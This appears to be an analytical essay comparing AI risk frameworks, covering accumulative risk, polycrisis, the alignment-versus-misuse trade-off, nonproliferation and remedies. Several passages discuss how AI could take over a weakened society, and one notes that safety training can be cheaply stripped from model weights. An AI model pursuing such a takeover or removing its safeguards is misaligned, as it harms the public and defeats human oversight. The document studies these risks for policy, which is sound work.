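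The distinction between intended and unintended harm is worth keeping as a way to describe causes, as long as one event can have several. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post based on work by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, likewise treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. A commenter suggested using the law's finer scale, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to genuine accident. On that scale, the gang acted with intent, the developer was reckless and the hospitals were negligent. An analyst can avoid double counting by listing each final loss once, with all its causes beside it.

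### What overlap does to the total

Suppose four risks each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding the probabilities gives 40 per cent, which is correct only if no two catastrophes can happen together. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. If they always occur together, it is 10 per cent.

Risks that always occur together may still need different policies. If the four risks are the same event under different names, preventing it removes the whole 10 per cent chance. If they are separate disasters that share a trigger, preventing one of them still leaves a 10 per cent chance of the other three.

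Real risks often share causes without always occurring together. Suppose there is a one in four chance of an all-out race between AI companies. Each risk has a 31 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the race happens and a 3 per cent chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance is still 10 per cent.

| What people prevent | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% |
| One of the four risks | 23% |
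| The race | 11% |

A list of catastrophes would leave out the AI race, even though preventing the race would achieve more than removing any one of the four risks. The Delphi study did include competition, but it collected no joint probabilities, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the other risks comes from competition.

### Small harms and a final shock

Harms can also cause one another. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could threaten humanity's survival. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken institutions, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

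Her example is set in 2040. Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use poorly secured household devices to attack infrastructure. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, and people who have lost trust in their institutions riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Under gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people could lose their influence while everything kept running.

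Under the Pareto formula for heavy-tailed losses, weaker institutions raise the risk of collapse even if shocks get no worse. Suppose a country suffers one shock a year, with a = 1.2, and can absorb any shock up to 100 times the minimum size. Its yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 251. If accumulated harms halve what it can absorb, the chance rises to 1 in 109. If they reduce it to a tenth, the chance is 1 in 16.

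*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explains how AI could weaken a society through a polycrisis, in which harms interact and do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, partly because people who are shut out of the elite may try to overthrow it. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities may see little reason to act, while false information makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what to do.

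Bales thinks a society in this state would be easier for AI to take over. Powerful people might already have put AI systems in charge of large organisations, so a system would need less ability, and less desire for power, to seize the rest. Concentrated power is also easier to capture, because a single strike may be enough. Bales notes that some people use this to explain why Spain conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America, where power was more dispersed.

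*Misalignment or misuse?* gives a reason to doubt that the state of society matters so much. If a hostile system is powerful enough to take over suddenly, people will have little influence on the outcome, however good their institutions are. Which view is right depends on how far ahead of people the AI is, since good institutions can do more against a weaker system.

Bales argues only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to study. He focuses on interactions that make matters worse and largely sets aside helpful ones, such as an accident that leads to better regulation. His paper therefore doesn't show whether the overall effect of interactions would be good or bad.

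### Why small failures may give no warning

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out in a reply to Cappelen and colleagues that accidents are less likely to prompt better rules when the risk is accumulative. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties didn't lead to stricter regulation. The system could absorb shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point.

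She also questions their survival story about scientific barriers to powerful AI. Accumulative risk comes from how widely institutions use AI and how closely they are connected, so it could keep growing even if the models stopped improving.

The usual way of approving technology, one use at a time, can hide this growth. Suppose 1,000 uses of AI each add an independent 0.01 per cent chance of collapse. A regulator may approve every one, although together they create a risk of about 9.5 per cent. Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle, under which governments should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm, doesn't solve this. It can support approving each use when decisions are assessed separately and caution when they are assessed together, and it gives no rule for choosing between the two assessments.

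### Accumulation or a run of separate harms?

A rising number of AI incidents could mean that society is becoming more fragile, or just that people are using AI more and having more separate accidents. Recovery times could help distinguish the two. In 2009, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues described how complex systems often recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If hospitals took three days to recover from a typical cyberattack in 2026 and nine days from a similar one in 2030, they would probably have become less resilient. If attacks tripled but recovery still took three days, the harms would be adding up without making each other worse.

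Researchers could also test Bales's definition directly. Suppose a blackout alone causes ten deaths in a city, a campaign of false emergency messages alone causes two, and both together cause 40. The separate effects add up to 12 deaths, so the interaction accounts for the other 28. If both together caused only 12, there would be no sign of interaction. Cities that suffer both may have been worse run to begin with, so researchers would have to compare similar cities or use simulations.

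Vredenburgh points to the stress tests that central banks use to see whether banks could survive a sudden shock. A health ministry could similarly switch off a hospital's AI scheduling system for a day to see whether the staff could manage without it. Without such tests, the accumulative hypothesis is hard to disprove, because resilience can decline unnoticed during years of calm.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by arguing that its complexity helps people decide what to monitor. Her argument is a good reason to start measuring, but it isn't evidence that harms are accumulating. She accepts that researchers still need better ways to identify dangerous thresholds and calculate how smaller risks combine.

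The weakest step is the claim that people could not recover. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the global disruption from COVID-19. But those connections also helped people respond, since scientists shared the virus's genome early and companies shipped vaccines around the world.

Kasirzadeh presents the accumulative view as a way to unify separate approaches to AI risk. It connects three of the four frameworks, because economic harm and abuses of power can weaken the institutions that would otherwise contain a tail event, but it does less to connect them with the alignment-based framework. She also proposes separate remedies, with central control of advanced AI for decisive risks and a network of specialised monitoring bodies for accumulative ones. Her account gives people who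 fear sudden catastrophes and people who fear slow ones more reason to support each other's work, but they can accept all of her account and still disagree about which risk should take priority.

### When better alignment makes misuse easier

Some remedies conflict even when people agree on the risks. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that many techniques for aligning AI plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. Training a model to follow instructions and give accurate answers makes it less likely to work against its users, but also more useful to a terrorist. In 2022, Anthropic researchers introduced a method of training models on feedback from AI and acknowledged that it would also make harmful systems easier to train.

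The paper concludes that this trade-off is plausible in practice but not inevitable. It depends partly on whose goals the system serves. A system that serves only its owner gives no weight to the people the owner wants to harm. One that considers everyone's interests would be less useful to a dictator, but this protection fails if someone retrains the system. Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove current safety training.

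The paper also distinguishes static alignment, where a system's goals match a person's at one time, from dynamic alignment, where they keep matching as the person's goals change. Suppose a general wants to defend parliament when engineers build his robots, but later decides to overthrow it. Dynamically aligned robots would help him, while statically aligned ones would not. But a system with fixed goals can become misaligned as people's legitimate wishes change.

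A very capable system might resist misuse if that were one of its goals. But safety researchers often want people to be able to correct an AI system, and anyone who can correct it can also redirect it. Partial alignment could be the worst case, if a system were obedient enough to help with one catastrophic attack but not reliable enough to rule out an AI takeover.

Alignment research can still be worthwhile even if it raises the risk of misuse. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20 per cent, the chance of catastrophic misuse is 10 per cent, and the two are independent. If alignment research cuts the takeover risk to 5 per cent, it does more good than harm unless it raises the misuse risk above 24 per cent. If the takeover risk is only 5 per cent and the research cuts it to 1, raising the misuse risk from 10 to 14 per cent would cancel the benefit. People who think a takeover is unlikely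 therefore have more reason to worry about the added risk of misuse.

Some safety work may avoid the problem. *Misalignment or misuse?* recommends research on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when users try to trick it, and on control methods, which limit the damage from a misaligned system. The paper covers only a few alignment techniques and describes the question as speculative, so researchers should check each new technique separately.

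### Nonproliferation or resilience?

Restricting access to powerful models can keep them away from terrorists, but it leaves a few companies and governments with the exclusive access that coup researchers fear. Publishing a model's weights prevents that exclusive access and lets independent researchers study the model, but it also lets more people misuse it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on nonproliferation in an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary government controls on what companies release. They say nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Its core methods are well known, and models that anyone can download are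 only months behind the best. To keep an ability scarce for longer, a government would have to license new models and restrict open ones. The government would need more power as AI improved, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat the policy.

They would put more effort into resilience. Their main example is cybersecurity. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, the main response was to improve software and pay people who reported flaws, not to restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws at a scale no human can match have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from them.

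Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this transition was painful, since 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also accept that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today, and that restricting advanced models might help in the short run. Resilience is also politically difficult because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many organisations, while a president can restrict an AI company much more quickly.

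The strongest reply is that attack may outpace defence in some fields, especially biology. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured before anyone can distribute it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, about 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first approval of a vaccine that had completed large trials. By the end of 2020, countries had reported about 1.8 million deaths. Defenders also have to prepare for many pathogens, while an attacker needs only one that works.

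Narayanan and Kapoor respond that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. They recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. Their argument has some support from the Active Site trial, in which AI did not help novices complete the core laboratory tasks. But screening is also a form of nonproliferation, because it keeps dangerous materials from the wrong people. It may be easier to enforce than limits on AI because it controls physical goods.

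A delay helps only if defenders use it. The PHP Foundation kept two critical flaws private for months, which gave the largest hosting companies time to install the fixes. A few months would not be enough to develop and distribute a new vaccine, so restrictions on biological abilities would have to last longer, or governments would need masks, air filters and vaccine factories ready in advance. Restricting only the most dangerous biological abilities would concentrate less power than restricting every advanced model, because the public could still use the models for everything else.

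### Four remedies against four frameworks

The table shows whether each remedy helps, harms or has no clear effect under each framework. These ratings are judgements about typical versions of the remedies, and several could change with a different design.

| Remedy | Alignment-based | Political-regulatory | Long-tail | Economic-systemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | **Help:** fewer systems pursue unintended goals | **Harm:** rulers get more obedient systems | **No clear effect:** fewer accidents, but better tools for attackers | **No clear effect:** better advice for voters, but faster replacement of workers |
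| Limits on access | **No clear effect:** fewer unsupervised copies, but less independent research | **Harm:** a few people control the best systems | **Help:** fewer attackers get capable models, at least for a time | **No clear effect:** slower adoption, but profits go to fewer companies |
| Checks on power | **Help:** outsiders can stop a careless developer | **Help:** courts, officials and rivals can block a seizure of power | **No clear effect:** more scrutiny, but more people with access who could leak a model | **Help:** voters can still claim a share of AI income |
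| Income and ownership policy | **No clear effect:** developers train systems in the same way | **No clear effect:** wide ownership spreads power, but rulers can threaten to stop payments | **No clear effect:** attackers remain, though less unrest could help recovery | **Help:** people keep an income if wages fall |

Checks on power help under three frameworks and do no clear harm under any. This fits Bales's tentative suggestion that people should focus on preventing extreme concentrations of power and protecting society's ability to respond to problems together. But counting the cells doesn't produce a ranking, because one large benefit can be worth more than three small ones.

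A remedy's design matters most where the table shows that the remedy causes harm. Forethought's safeguards against coups, such as law-abiding AI and shared access to powerful systems, could reduce the harm from both alignment research and limits on access. The form of an income policy also matters, because a government can take away a monthly payment more easily than shares that people own.

### Measures that help under several frameworks

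*Misalignment or misuse?* looks for "uniform improvements", measures that could reduce the risk of either takeover or misuse without increasing the other. Its examples include slowing the race between developers, making them liable for harm, and giving outside assessors full access to systems so they can test them before release. The paper also suggests requiring companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers.

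Some of these ideas have support from people who otherwise disagree about AI. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) brings together Narayanan and Kapoor and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI radically transforms the world within a decade. Both camps support transparency from developers, independent audits and greater government capacity to track AI. They also want to prevent AI from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself without monitoring.

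Keeping people in control of critical systems helps under all four frameworks. If engineers can still run a power grid without AI, a misaligned system can't take it over as easily, and a ruler still needs people who might refuse an order. A software fault is also less likely to black out the whole country, and the engineers keep some of their bargaining power. But the grid may be slower or more expensive to run, so competing companies will be tempted to remove the engineers unless a rule requires every company to keep them.

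Other measures need more careful design. An audit does little to check power if the government can appoint a single friendly auditor. Publishing accident reports can help every developer, but publishing exactly how far ahead each company is could intensify a race, judging by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. A register of people who rent computing power could help investigators find a terrorist, but an authoritarian government could also use it to find its critics.

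A measure that helps under every framework can do less good than one aimed at the largest risk. In the earlier survival example, reducing all four risks by a tenth would raise the chance of a good outcome by about 3 percentage points, while halving only the economic risk, the largest at 20 per cent, would raise it by about 8. But if the economic risk were really 2 per cent, halving it would add less than 1 point, and the broad measure would add about 2. Broad measures are therefore most useful to people who are unsure which risk is largest.
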